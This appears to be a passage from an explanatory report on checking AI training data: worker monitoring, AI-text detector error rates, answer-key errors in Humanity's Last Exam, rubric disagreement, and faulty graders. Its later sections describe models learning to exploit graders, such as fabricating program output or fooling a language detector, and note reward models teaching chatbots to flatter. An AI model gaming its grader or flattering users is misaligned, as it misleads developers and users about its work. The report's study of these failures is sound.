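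Five experts read the answers of the remaining 665 people and sorted them by behavior. "Fast deceivers" typed gibberish or pasted the same text into several boxes. "Smart deceivers" followed the required format but wrote irrelevant words, such as "one, two, three" when the survey asked for keywords. Fast deceivers finished soonest on average, so a minimum completion time would catch a good deal of gibberish but would work less well against smart deceivers, who took longer and made up about 13 percent of the 665.

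The researchers also scored each person by the share of written answers that the experts found unacceptable. People with worse scores tended to finish sooner, and the correlation had a magnitude of 0.51 among those who failed an attention check and 0.37 among those who passed. Even the stronger correlation means completion time accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in scores. A little over 6 percent of the group were honest people who gave valid answers but failed an attention check, and they were the slowest of all the types that failed.

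One finding supports checking workers' answers early. Of the workers whose first written answer was acceptable and whose second was not, more than 95 percent gave at least one more unacceptable answer. But all workers got the questions in the same order, and describing a past job takes more effort than giving its title, so some may simply have struggled with the harder questions. Gadiraju and colleagues called bad answers "malicious" but acknowledged that no one can tell a worker's intentions from answers alone.

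### Recording the worker's screen

Vendors now collect much more data about workers than their clicks. Josh Dzieza reported in The Verge and New York Magazine in March 2026 that Mercor uses monitoring software called Insightful to manage more than 30,000 workers.

Outlier, Scale AI's freelance platform, monitors some projects with a tool that captures the worker's screen about once a minute and sometimes records video, according to Popular AI's description of an Outlier notice dated 19 August 2026. Workers start the tool themselves. Those who refuse can stay on Outlier but can't do paid work on the monitored projects. The images may include other tabs, notifications and private messages. Scale AI says the tool doesn't record the webcam, the microphone or keystrokes that aren't visible on the screen.

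Automated checks of these screenshots can lead to suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single screenshot. A screenshot can show that a chatbot was on the screen, which is stronger evidence than a short completion time. But it may not show what the worker used the chatbot for, so someone who asked it about dinner during a break could look much like someone who asked it for an answer.

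Noyb's October 2026 privacy complaints also concern other records. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), relaying Reuters' reporting, says that up to 19 trackers follow workers on Outlier and that keystrokes and mouse movements are among the data recorded every few seconds. DiPLab, a Paris research collective, found that someone could turn the resulting file into a video of the whole work session. These trackers are separate from the screen-recording tool, and Scale AI disputes the complaints. The finding doesn't show that the company uses such videos to judge anyone's work. If it did, a reviewer could watch a worker write an answer sentence by sentence, which would help honest workers as well as expose misconduct.

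### Software that judges the text

AI-text detectors need no recording of the work. Some are classifiers trained on examples of human and model writing. Others measure how predictable each word is, because language models tend to choose likely words. A high score doesn't prove that a model wrote the text, because people can also write text that resembles the model-written examples or is unusually predictable.

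A detector that is accurate on one kind of text may not be accurate on another. Veselovsky and colleagues could train their classifier on the same task their workers were doing, but a vendor's general-purpose detector has to handle legal memos, chemistry solutions and ratings of jokes. The models used to write these may also be newer than the detector.

People writing in a second language are at particular risk of being wrongly flagged because they may rely on common words and standard phrases, which makes their text more predictable. A detector tested mostly on native speakers could have a low average error rate and still often be wrong about these writers.

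Edited text causes a different problem because it may not be correct to classify it as either human-written or model-written. One contractor might write a critique and use software to fix the grammar, while another has a chatbot write the critique and then corrects a few sentences. A detector could give both texts the same score, even under rules that allow the first and forbid the second. It can't determine who supplied the ideas or which rule applies.

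Scale AI's supervisors were advised to run submissions through one such tool, ZeroGPT. In a document that Cox obtained, the people managing contractors for OpenAI forbid reviewers to use GPTZero, a different product, or any other detector, explaining, "They are not reliable." Cox quotes no test results to support that judgment, so it is better evidence of what the managers believed than of how often detectors fail.

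### Why an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the people it flags

Even a detector with known error rates can't tell a vendor how likely a flagged worker is to be guilty. That also depends on how much of the work is model-written to begin with, which statisticians call the base rate. Let b be the base rate, s the share of model-written work that the detector catches, and f the share of human work that it wrongly flags. Then:

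P(model-written, given a flag) = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

Suppose a detector catches 80 percent of model-written answers and wrongly flags 5 percent of human ones. The table shows the results when a vendor runs it on 2,000 answers.

| Share of answers that are model-written | Model-written answers flagged | Human answers flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 480 | 70 | 87% |
| 5% | 80 | 95 | 46% |
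| 1% | 16 | 99 | 14% |

With a 5 percent base rate, most flags are wrong, because there are 19 human answers for every model-written one. If Xu and Malkin's estimates for the five-minute survey were exactly right, about 99 percent of this detector's flags would be correct on Mechanical Turk, compared with 58 percent on Prolific.

The base rate also falls when a vendor enforces its rules. If dismissals and warnings cut model use from 30 percent of answers to 5 percent, a flag that used to be right seven times out of eight will be right slightly less than half the time. If the vendor keeps dismissing everyone the software flags, it will be dismissing mostly innocent people, while its records will look as if the detector is still catching misconduct.

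The vendor can require a higher detector score before it acts. Suppose a higher cutoff catches only half of the model-written answers but wrongly flags just 0.5 percent of human ones. At the 5 percent base rate, 84 percent of flagged answers would be model-written. The vendor can also look for a second clue. Suppose people who use models are four times as likely as others to finish very quickly, and that speed is unrelated to whether the detector makes a mistake. Then a flagged answer that also arrived very quickly has a 77 percent chance of being model-written, up from 46 percent. But a second clue adds little if it has the same cause as the first. Someone who learned English from business textbooks may use both stock phrases and tidy punctuation, so noticing both isn't much better evidence than noticing either.

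An average error rate can hide large differences between groups of workers. Suppose a fifth of the workers write in a second language, and the detector wrongly flags 17 percent of their honest answers but only 2 percent of everyone else's. The overall false-positive rate is still 5 percent. If 5 percent of each group's answers involve misconduct, a flag is correct 68 percent of the time for native speakers but only 20 percent of the time for second-language writers.

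Waiting for several flags doesn't fix this, because the same writing style sets off the detector repeatedly. If the vendor removes anyone with at least 12 flags in 100 answers, an honest person whose answers are wrongly flagged 2 percent of the time is almost certainly safe, but one whose answers are wrongly flagged 17 percent of the time has about a 93 percent chance of removal.

### Contractors on OpenAI's projects

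The best public account of how vendors apply such evidence is Joseph Cox's reporting for the technology site 404 Media. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, Cox (2026) described how some of OpenAI's contractors read a real ChatGPT user's prompt, summarize what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique several possible replies. A chatbot could easily write these short summaries and critiques for them.

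A week later, on 22 September 2026, Cox reported the dismissals over AI use. He drew on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on various OpenAI projects, some of which can include more than ten thousand people. Two of the three said people had lost their jobs over AI use. One said this happened "all the time" and that AI use was about the only thing that would get someone removed immediately.

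Another contractor admitted doing it and shared what they said was their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. "I just needed a little boost," the contractor told Cox, adding that the work had brought no joy or sense of contributing to society.

Other contractors do much of the checking for misconduct. They look for signs such as repeated words, certain punctuation habits and very fast completion, and their instructions are to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue." They must not tell the people they review why they suspect AI, because that would make AI use easier to hide.

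Mercor told Cox that it invests heavily in tools and systems to detect misuse, and that it removes people only once it has confirmed that they used AI. Its statement doesn't explain what counts as confirmation. Detection tools include monitoring software such as Insightful, so Mercor can invest in them even though reviewers on an OpenAI project aren't allowed to use text detectors. OpenAI declined to comment on the dismissals.

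Cox granted the contractors anonymity because they weren't permitted to speak to the press, so outsiders can't check who they are. The documents are good evidence of the rules, if they are genuine. The admission is fairly credible because it reflects badly on the person who made it. None of this shows how common AI use was, or how many of the dismissed people had used it.

Text detectors don't help against sabotage, such as that of the contractor who told Cox about deliberately picking the worst answers. "It does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse," the contractor said, though they doubted it mattered much with hundreds of other people rating answers. They may be right, since if 300 raters split the work equally, each supplies a third of 1 percent of the ratings.

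The contractor also admitted choosing at random, which might show up as implausibly short reading times. But a rater who reads both answers carefully and then deliberately picks the worse one would leave the same log as a conscientious one. The older checks work better against this kind of sabotage, because a few comparisons in which one answer is plainly wrong would expose it quickly.

### Who checks the reviewers

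Reviewers who rely on judgment instead of software still miss some model-written work and wrongly suspect some human work, so the formula above applies to them too. If 5 percent of the work were model-written, and reviewers also caught 80 percent of it and wrongly suspected 5 percent of human work, 46 percent of their suspicions would be correct. A vendor can measure a detector's error rates in minutes by running it on a thousand examples of known origin, but measuring reviewers' error rates takes planning.

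The reviewers in Cox's account consulted one another in Slack channels for advice, where many people posted an example and asked "Is this AI?" According to one contractor, "Usually the answer is yes." That could mean that reviewers are good at picking out suspicious cases, but it could just as easily mean that they share the same beliefs about what AI writing looks like. The people answering saw the same text and already knew that a colleague was suspicious, so their agreement adds little evidence. The group won't find out it was wrong unless someone later learns how the contractor wrote the answer.

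A vendor could test its reviewers with something like gold questions, mixing in answers that people wrote under observation and answers that a model wrote. The observed writers should include second-language speakers, and the topics should match the real work. The test needs to be fairly large, because if a reviewer wrongly suspects five of 100 human answers, the reviewer's true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 11 percent.

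A second reviewer who doesn't know about the first one's suspicion would also help. If two reviewers with the error rates above made mistakes independently, and the vendor acted only when both suspected an answer, they would catch 64 percent of model-written work and wrongly flag 0.25 percent of human work. If 5 percent of all answers were model-written, 93 percent of the answers both reviewers suspected would be model-written. If both had learned the same list of signs, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and that 93 percent could fall most of the way back to 46 percent.

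Secrecy about the signs makes these problems harder to notice. Reviewers have a good reason for it, since workers who know that a certain phrase is a sign can leave it out. But nobody outside the review team, including the workers who would know best, can then point out that a sign is useless, for instance because a whole country's schools teach people to write that way.

### When the accusation is wrong

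Suppose that 500 of a project's 10,000 contractors submit model-written work, and that the vendor reviews one answer from each person, with the same error rates as before. It will correctly identify 400 people and wrongly accuse 475 others. If it removes all 875, the 475 innocent contractors lose their income from the project, the developer loses people who were doing what it paid for, and the 100 people the vendor missed stay on the project.

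Accused workers often struggle to defend themselves. They can't easily prove that they didn't use a chatbot, and an innocent worker can't tell which answer to defend from a letter that cites only "authenticity." They may also be unable to get the records. According to disputed allegations by noyb, as reported by Popular AI, four Outlier contributors asked for their personal data and received no reply.

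Process evidence could protect workers. A recording in which someone types a critique, deletes half of it and starts again is much better evidence of human work than the style of the final text. But under Outlier's notice, the company keeps ordinary screen captures for only seven days unless it selects them for an investigation. If a reviewer becomes suspicious of an answer two weeks later, the images that might have cleared its writer could already be gone. Short retention is better for privacy, but the vendor could let workers choose to keep their own recordings until the period for disputing a decision ends.

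A vendor can keep its list of signs of misconduct private and still give accused workers a way to respond. It can identify the answer in question, ask the worker to explain their reasoning, and have someone who hasn't heard the accusation judge the explanation. A lawyer who wrote a legal analysis should usually be able to say why they rejected the obvious argument. The explanation can't prove who wrote the answer, because a capable lawyer could also explain a chatbot's analysis after reading it closely, and an honest one may have forgotten the details of an answer from last month. But the vendor would at least learn whether the worker has the expertise it hired them for before deciding whether to remove them.

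## Checking written answers, questions and rubrics

An answer written by a person can still be bad. When workers write answers instead of choosing from a few options, the requester has no stored key to check them against. The requester can't use a majority vote either, because five workers will write five different answers.

Someone therefore has to read the work. If a lawyer spends four hours on an analysis and a second lawyer repeats the research to check it, the buyer pays for eight hours. A reviewer who reads the analysis for 20 minutes costs a twelfth as much as the author, but will mostly catch mistakes that can be spotted without redoing the research.

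### Adding questions with checkable answers

One way to check an opinion is to ask for it alongside a question that has a right answer. Kittur, Chi and Suh (2008) tried this with 14 Wikipedia articles in *Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk*. They paid workers five cents to rate an article on qualities such as accuracy and neutrality, and to describe the improvements it needed. They then compared the ratings with those of Wikipedia administrators, who are experienced editors.

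Of the 210 comments, 102 were useless. Some workers wrote "None", and others pasted the same suggestion under every article. The researchers also counted responses that came in implausibly fast, which brought the share flagged as possibly invalid to 59 percent of all responses. Eight of the 58 workers submitted 73 percent of the flagged responses.

In a second experiment, workers had to answer new questions before rating the article: they counted its references, images and sections, and gave four to six keywords that summarized it. The requester can easily check the counts, and workers who answer honestly have to look through the article before they rate it. Faking the answers convincingly would take about as much effort as doing the job.

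| Measure | Original task | With checkable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid comments | 48.6% | 2.5% |
| Finished in under a minute | 30.5% | 6.5% |
| Median time | 1 min 30 s | 4 min 6 s |
| Correlation with administrators' ratings | 0.50 | 0.66 |

The drop in invalid comments is far too large to be chance. Some of it may be because the second experiment asked workers to explain their rating instead of suggesting improvements, which is probably easier. The evidence that the ratings improved is much weaker, because with only 14 articles, a rise in correlation from 0.50 to 0.66 could easily be chance. The pay also stayed at five cents, so hourly earnings at the median pace fell from $2.00 to $0.73, which may have driven away people looking for quick money.

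A worker today could have a chatbot count the references and suggest the keywords, so the method no longer guarantees that anyone has looked at the article.

### Finding, fixing and verifying

Checkable questions show that a worker has engaged with the material, but they don't repair bad writing. Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2010) worked on that problem in *Soylent*, a Microsoft Word add-in that sent passages to Mechanical Turk workers for editing. Their rule of thumb was that about 30 percent of open-ended work was poor. In their tests, 37 of 126 suggestions for shortening a text were ungrammatical, as were 28 of 62 proofreading corrections.

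Some workers did too little. One person, given a school essay full of mistakes, corrected a single misspelled word, the only one that a web browser would have underlined. Others did too much, like the worker who reworded a phrase by adding ten synonyms in a row. The researchers' solution was to divide the job among different people:

1. Find: about ten workers each mark at least one passage that needs attention. The software keeps any passage that at least 20 percent of them marked.
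2. Fix: three to five other workers rewrite each of those passages.
3. Verify: three to five new workers vote on the rewrites. Nobody can vote on their own.

This system prevents lazy workers from choosing the easiest mistake to fix and overeager workers from rewriting the whole paragraph. In the proofreading test, the workers found 33 of 49 errors and the process fixed 29 of them, while Microsoft Word's grammar checker found 15.

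The verification step was less impressive by itself. When workers shortened texts, the voters removed 19 of the 37 ungrammatical edits, along with 15 good ones. This lowered the share of ungrammatical edits from 29 to 20 percent, or 18 of the remaining 92. Shortening a paragraph cost $1.41 on average, of which only 48 cents paid for rewriting and the rest paid for finding the passages and voting on the results.

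Bernstein and colleagues had the impression that workers were better at judging edits than at producing them. This is plausible for grammar, since most readers can recognize an ungrammatical sentence, but less plausible for specialist material. In one text, workers failed to correct "GUI" to "GUIs" because they didn't know what a GUI was, and more voters wouldn't have helped. The method also works best for local changes. Kittur (2015), introducing a reprint of the paper, pointed out that quality can suffer when an edit affects a large area or several separate ones. Legal arguments often have this problem, because an early mistake can undermine the conclusion.

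### Authors, reviewers and auditors

Vendors of expert data also have different people produce and judge the work, but they usually have one author write each whole piece. A reviewer then approves it or sends it back, and an auditor rechecks a sample of the approved work. The audit also shows which reviewers approve work they should have sent back.

Suppose writers submit 1,000 answers and 30 percent are poor. If reviewers catch 70 percent of the poor ones and wrongly reject 5 percent of the good ones, 755 answers get through and 12 percent of those are poor. A second round of review with the same error rates would bring this down to 4 percent, but only if the second reviewers err independently of the first. That's unlikely, because the 90 poor answers that survived the first round will tend to have the least obvious faults. An auditor who samples 50 of the 755 answers should expect to find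 about six poor ones, if the auditor can recognize them.

Reviewers usually see the author's answer and explanation before forming their own view. This saves time, but a fluent explanation can persuade a reviewer who would have reached a different answer alone. The safest check is to have the reviewer solve the problem first, but this takes as much work as the original task.

### How experts wrote and reviewed Humanity's Last Exam

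The best-documented case of this kind of review is the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, because outsiders could read the questions and check them. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI organized the benchmark, a set of very hard questions across many academic subjects. In *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Phan, Gatti and colleagues describe how they built it.

Contributors competed for a $500,000 prize fund, which paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Everyone who got a question into the exam could also become a co-author of the paper. Before submitting a question, a contributor had to show that leading AI models got it wrong. The organizers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this filter.

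Those questions then went through two rounds of expert review. Reviewers didn't have to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes. The rule is understandable, since five minutes for each of 13,000 questions comes to more than 1,000 hours. But it meant that the most difficult solutions, which most needed checking, were the most likely to go unchecked.

The first release contained 3,000 questions, according to Scale AI, and the organizers paid people who reported errors until 21 March 2025. The version that researchers audited later that year had 2,500.

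### The dispute over its chemistry and biology answers

In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, published an audit of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. For the audit, FutureHouse used its own agent, Crow, and independent experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 30 percent of the official answers and supported about 50 percent. The other 20 percent depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* puts the share of incorrect or misleading answers at about 29 percent.

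FutureHouse had an interest in showing that its agent could do this well. A contradiction in the literature isn't proof of error, because papers can be wrong and some experts know things from the laboratory that nobody has published. But the organizers wanted questions with unambiguous answers, so the 20 percent that depended on interpretation were a problem too. One question Ríos mentions, about which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in a particular year, is closer to a riddle than to a test of chemistry.

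The organizers responded by revising their paper in September 2025. Phan and colleagues reported that experts disagreed with 15.4 percent of the answers overall and with about 18 percent in a sample from biology, chemistry and health. The second figure rose to 25 percent if a single expert's dissent counted against an answer, close to FutureHouse's result. They also cited HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, as evidence that physicians often disagree about complex questions.

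Much of the gap between 18 and 30 percent could therefore come from the rule for counting objections. Suppose 20 percent of the answers are really wrong, and three experts independently examine each one. Each expert spots a wrong answer 70 percent of the time and wrongly objects to a right one 5 percent of the time. If a single objection counts, the measured error rate will be 31 percent. If two of the three must object, it will be 16 percent.

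Neither figure in this example is the true rate, and the organizers' 18 percent isn't necessarily closer than FutureHouse's 30 percent. Requiring several experts to object prevents some false alarms, but it also discards valid objections when only one specialist knows why the answer is wrong. Even the lowest estimate, 15.4 percent, is high for an answer key. If the disputed answers are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score below 85 percent.

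### Questions that models fail are more likely to have wrong answers

The filter that made the exam hard probably also raised its error rate. If a question's official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the question passes the filter.

Let w be the share of submitted questions with wrong official answers, a the chance that a model correctly answers a sound question, and m the chance that it happens to give the same wrong answer as the author. With one model as the filter:

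Share of surviving questions with wrong answers = w(1 − m) / [w(1 − m) + (1 − w)(1 − a)]

Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong answers, and the model's answer matches the wrong answer on two of those 50. The table shows what happens as the model improves.

| Model's accuracy on sound questions | Sound questions that survive | Questions with wrong answers that survive | Share with wrong answers |
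|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 48 | 9% |
| 80% | 190 | 48 | 20% |
| 90% | 95 | 48 | 34% |
| 95% | 48 | 48 | 50% |

In every row, 5 percent of the contributors' questions have wrong answers. A better model removes more of the sound questions but hardly any of the flawed ones. Ambiguous questions also remain, because the model may choose a reasonable interpretation that the author didn't intend.

In the real exam, about 19 percent of attempts passed the filter. If 3.5 percent of attempts had wrong answers and nearly all of those passed, questions with wrong answers would make up about 18 percent of the 13,000 that went to reviewers. This is only an illustration, since contributors could try several versions of a question and the reviewers later rejected most of the questions. But it shows that the error rates in these audits could arise even if the experts weren't careless.

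The same problem affects anyone who pays for questions that a model can't answer, as AI developers now often do. A developer who uses such a filter needs more human checking per question afterward, and more still with each new model. The checking can start with questions on which several good models give the same answer and it differs from the author's. Models share many mistakes, so their agreement doesn't prove the author wrong, but it's a good reason to have another expert solve the question without seeing the official answer.

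### A later correction of the whole exam

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, tried to correct all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation separately, and several AI models made eight attempts at each question. Experts on the team then decided which questions to keep. If a question looked repairable, two groups of experts independently proposed corrections, and the team's experts chose between the corrections or combined them.

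Reviewers approved 668 questions (27 percent) as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score, so more than 27 percent of the exam was right.

The test results give a better idea of how many questions had serious faults. GPT-5.2 gained 38 percentage points on text-only questions where the team had changed the question or the answer, and about 10 points over all text-only questions. Unchanged questions shouldn't have contributed to the gain, so the changed ones must have made up about 26 percent of the total. Some changes only fixed notation, but most answer faults were wrong answers, including 71 percent of those in chemistry and 97 percent in biology and medicine.

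The same method gives each model's approximate accuracy on the questions that the team hadn't changed.

| Model | Changed questions, original version | Changed questions, corrected version | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 49% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20% | 50% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14% | 52% | 40% |
| Grok 4.1 | 8% | 43% | 24% |

Once corrected, the faulty questions were easier than the rest, especially for Grok 4.1, the weakest of the four models. This would be expected if some of them had got into the exam because their official answers were wrong rather than because they were hard, but there are other possible reasons. The "other" group includes the uncertain questions, some of which probably still have wrong answers. Models also helped check the questions and suggest repairs, so the corrected answers may lean toward what models tend to say. Human experts made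 the final decisions after seeing the models' work.

Some of the corrections are debatable. One question was about speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each word. It asked how often the larger model would accept a draft if the same model did both jobs. The original answer was slightly less than always, because computer chips round numbers differently in the two steps. Zhai and colleagues changed it to always, which is right in theory, but an engineer who had seen the rounding errors might still prefer the original. Specifying theory or practice in the question would have removed the ambiguity.

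### Writing a rubric and agreeing on it

Developers pay professionals to write rubrics for tasks such as marketing plans and medical consultations because these often have no short final answer, unlike the questions in Humanity's Last Exam.

*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their New Job Is Teaching AI to Replace Them"), an October 2026 article on the Chinese site ifeng, describes how this works at Mercor and similar companies. It draws on interviews with more than 30 workers. On one project, several hundred people wrote requests that a chatbot's users might make. For each request they wrote an ideal answer, then a rubric listing in detail the criteria that made it ideal. Each of these took hours, and other workers then reviewed them. Elsewhere, some people score rubrics, and others use finished rubrics to score chatbots' answers.

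Some customers want rubrics only for "stumpers", requests that current models can't handle. This is the same filter the exam used, with a rubric in place of the answer key. If one criterion is wrong, a model will lose points for a good answer, and the rubric's author will appear to have found a weakness in the model.

Time pressure makes such mistakes more likely. A retail expert told the reporter that the time allowed for each stumper fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software and asked chatbots how to change her request to make them fail. A chatbot can suggest a confusing request much faster than one that is both difficult and fair.

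Criteria written from an ideal answer also repeat any mistakes in its reasoning. The corrections to Humanity's Last Exam suggest how common such mistakes may be. Among the mathematics questions that Zhai and colleagues didn't approve at the first stage, 59.6 percent had valid answers but 65.9 percent had invalid explanations, so at least a quarter had both. Some of these explanations only lacked steps or used bad notation, but where the reasoning was wrong, a rubric that gave credit for each step would penalize a model for reasoning correctly.

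Experts may choose different criteria even when every criterion is correct. Suppose two doctors each write ten criteria for the same consultation, and six match. Together, their rubrics contain 14 different criteria, and the doctors agree on 43 percent of them. A model trained on one rubric will learn to do four things that the other doctor didn't ask for.

Rubric writers may also agree on the criteria but disagree about how much each one matters. For example, one lawyer might give ten points for stating a filing deadline and three for citing the right case, while another gives four and six. An answer with only the deadline would then outscore one with only the citation on the first lawyer's rubric, but not on the second's.

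Graders can also disagree when they apply a rubric. If two graders agree on each criterion 90 percent of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all 20 criteria of a rubric only 12 percent of the time. Their total scores may still be similar, because some differences cancel out. High agreement may just mean that nearly every answer meets most of the criteria. Agreement on the criteria that good and bad answers meet at different rates would be more informative.

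A buyer can test for these problems on a sample of requests. Two experts write rubrics independently, and a third person scores the same ten answers with both. If the two rubrics rank the answers differently, a model trained on one of them will learn that expert's preferences along with the skill the buyer wanted. The test roughly doubles the cost of each sampled rubric.

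## Why a written grader is harder to check than a label

A buyer can check a label by asking someone else the same question and comparing the answers. A written grader is a rule for scoring attempts that a model hasn't made yet, so there is no second answer to compare it with. Two experts can approve a rubric that still wrongly scores an answer neither of them imagined. The tests and scripts that vendors now sell with tasks can fail in the same way.

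### One answer and a rule for every answer

A worker who labels a picture "dog" makes one claim about one picture. If the label is wrong, it adds one bad example to a dataset of thousands.

According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which repairs a set of coding tasks, a grader must pass any attempt that does what the instructions ask and fail all the rest. Even a small programming task has more possible solutions than anyone could list. Yet *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who build collections of such tasks usually test each grader on only two versions of the code: the original programmer's fix, which should pass, and the unchanged code, which should fail. This shows that passing is possible, but not that the grader would pass a different correct fix or fail a different wrong one.

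Grading then gets harder during training. The model attempts each task many times, the grader scores the attempts, and training makes the behavior behind the higher scores more common. Wrong attempts late in training therefore come from a model already trained toward whatever the grader rewards, and they can differ a lot from the ones the vendor tested the grader on before selling the task.

Reward models are also rules, even though developers build them from labels. They have the same weakness, which is how chatbots learned to flatter their users.

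### What 300 correct rejections can show

Suppose a vendor collects 300 randomly chosen wrong attempts at a task, and the grader rejects all of them. If the grader's false-accept rate (the share of wrong attempts it passes) were 1 percent, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. At 95 percent confidence, the vendor can therefore rule out only rates above roughly 1 percent.

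Now suppose the rate really is 1 percent and a model makes 128 independent wrong attempts:

P(at least one false accept) = 1 − 0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 72%

| Wrong attempts tested, all failed | Highest false-accept rate still plausible | Chance of a false accept in 128 wrong attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | nearly 100% |
| 100 | 3% | 98% |
| 300 | 1% | 72% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 32% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 12% |

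The middle column is a worst case. The true rate could be zero.

The calculation assumes that the vendor knows which attempts are wrong, that the attempts are independent, and that the model will keep making the same kinds of mistakes. The last two assumptions are doubtful. A model tends to repeat itself, and if the 300 attempts are small variations on 20 approaches, the test rules out only false-accept rates above about 14 percent. Repetition also makes false accepts cluster, so a batch of 128 is less likely to contain any, but one that does may contain dozens.

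For a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and companies that build training tasks. Several wanted a model to succeed at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, partly to be sure that the task was possible. But if a task is impossible and its grader passes 1 percent of wrong attempts, there is a 72 percent chance that at least one of 128 attempts will pass, and the task will then look hard but fair.

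The interviewees put the usual price of a task at $200 to $2,000. If an expert needs ten minutes to decide whether an attempt is wrong, checking 300 attempts takes 50 hours and costs $2,500 at $50 an hour. A reviewer looking only for false accepts can save time by reading just the attempts that passed, but will miss every correct attempt that the grader failed.

### How one false accept can spread

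In a common training method, group relative policy optimization, the model makes a group of attempts at one task and each attempt gets a score relative to the others:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here r_i is 1 if attempt i passes and 0 if it fails. Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Suppose 10 of 128 attempts are correct, and the grader passes those 10 and one wrong attempt. Then A is about +3.3 for each of the 11 passing attempts and −0.3 for each failing one, so training reinforces the wrong attempt as strongly as the correct ones.

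If the false accept is the only pass in the group, it gets +11.3. Training therefore pushes hardest toward a single accepted mistake on tasks the model can't yet do. Some versions of the method leave out the division, which removes most of this difference, but they still reward the mistake.

As a rough illustration, suppose that each round of training doubles the odds of an accepted approach relative to a rejected one. If a trick that the grader accepts starts in 1 percent of attempts and no attempts are correct, the trick will appear in 56 percent of attempts after seven rounds. If another 1 percent of attempts were correct at the start, the trick and the correct approach would each reach 36 percent, because the grader rewards them equally.

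Random errors behave differently. Let a be the chance that the grader passes a wrong attempt and r the chance that it fails a correct one, whatever the attempt looks like. On average, a correct attempt earns 1 − r and a wrong one earns a. The difference between them is:

J = 1 − r − a

If both rates are 20 percent, J is 0.6, so correct attempts still earn more reward and the model learns, but more slowly. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40 percent of questions. The model still reached 72.0 percent on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9 percent with correct rewards, though a different model collapsed when only 30 percent of rewards were wrong. Random errors tend to average out because models can't learn to cause them, but a weak test accepts the same wrong program every time, so a model can learn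 to produce it.

### What false accepts and false rejects teach

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues compared the two errors on arithmetic problems, where the right answer can always be calculated. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and built one defect at a time into the grader. With a correct grader, the models' accuracy rose from about 20 percent to about 90 percent.

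False rejects mostly caused delays. When the grader failed correct answers that contained a common formatting symbol, the models dropped the symbol and then learned the arithmetic. In a more extreme version, the grader failed every answer written in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other added repetitive English words that made the language-detection software misclassify its answers. Both still improved at arithmetic. But if a grader rejects every correct attempt at a task, the model can't work around it and learns nothing from that task.

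False accepts did more lasting damage. When the grader passed any answer close enough to the right one, it was soon passing nearly everything, and the models stopped improving. In another version, the grader passed any answer containing a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi report accuracy of 85.6 percent with a correct grader, 64.3 percent when the word was "Certainly," and 0.6 percent when it was "python." A model can begin with "Certainly" and still do the sum properly, but "python" led it to write something resembling a computer program and make up the output.

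The number of errors a grader made at the start didn't predict how well the models trained with it would do. In one test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses the grader accepted, so that it passed only those that were too high or only those that were too low. This grader made fewer mistakes at first, but the models trained with it did worse, probably because it pushed them consistently in one direction.

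### Tests, reference answers and rubrics

Most graders for coding tasks use unit tests, small programs that run part of the code and check the result. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task to fix a tool that draws diagrams of Python code but ignored information about data types. The original programmer's fix included a new function called `get_annotation`. The tests load that function by name, but the task description never mentions it, so a model that fixes the tool but gives its function another name fails before the tests check any results.

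Other graders compare the model's final answer with a reference answer. They need rules for what counts as the same, since 1/2 and 0.5 are equal but look different. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics graders accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. The audit also found that one grader wrongly accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more. An error that small may do little harm in a physics problem, but being off by one is a common mistake in counting problems.

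Rubrics usually need another language model to decide which criteria an answer meets. In one study that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, a weak model graded medical answers during training. At first, the answers didn't meet 39 percent of the additional criteria it credited. That share later rose to 65 percent, so most of the apparent improvement was false. A stronger grading model showed no such trend. Even so, when models judged the answers without a rubric, they preferred the original, untrained model's answers on 78.4 percent of prompts. The rubric itself seems to have missed things that mattered, which a stronger grading model can't correct.

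### SWE-bench Verified

The best-known case of faulty graders is SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard measure of how well models write software. It is drawn from SWE-bench, a 2023 collection of problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem comes with the tests that accompanied the real fix. A model gets the code and a description of the problem, but not the tests.

OpenAI knew that some of these tests were unfair. In 2024, it had software engineers review 1,699 problems and kept 500. Three people reviewed each problem independently, and *UTBoost* (2025) reports that 93 developers took part. This was a careful and expensive review by the standards of data labeling.

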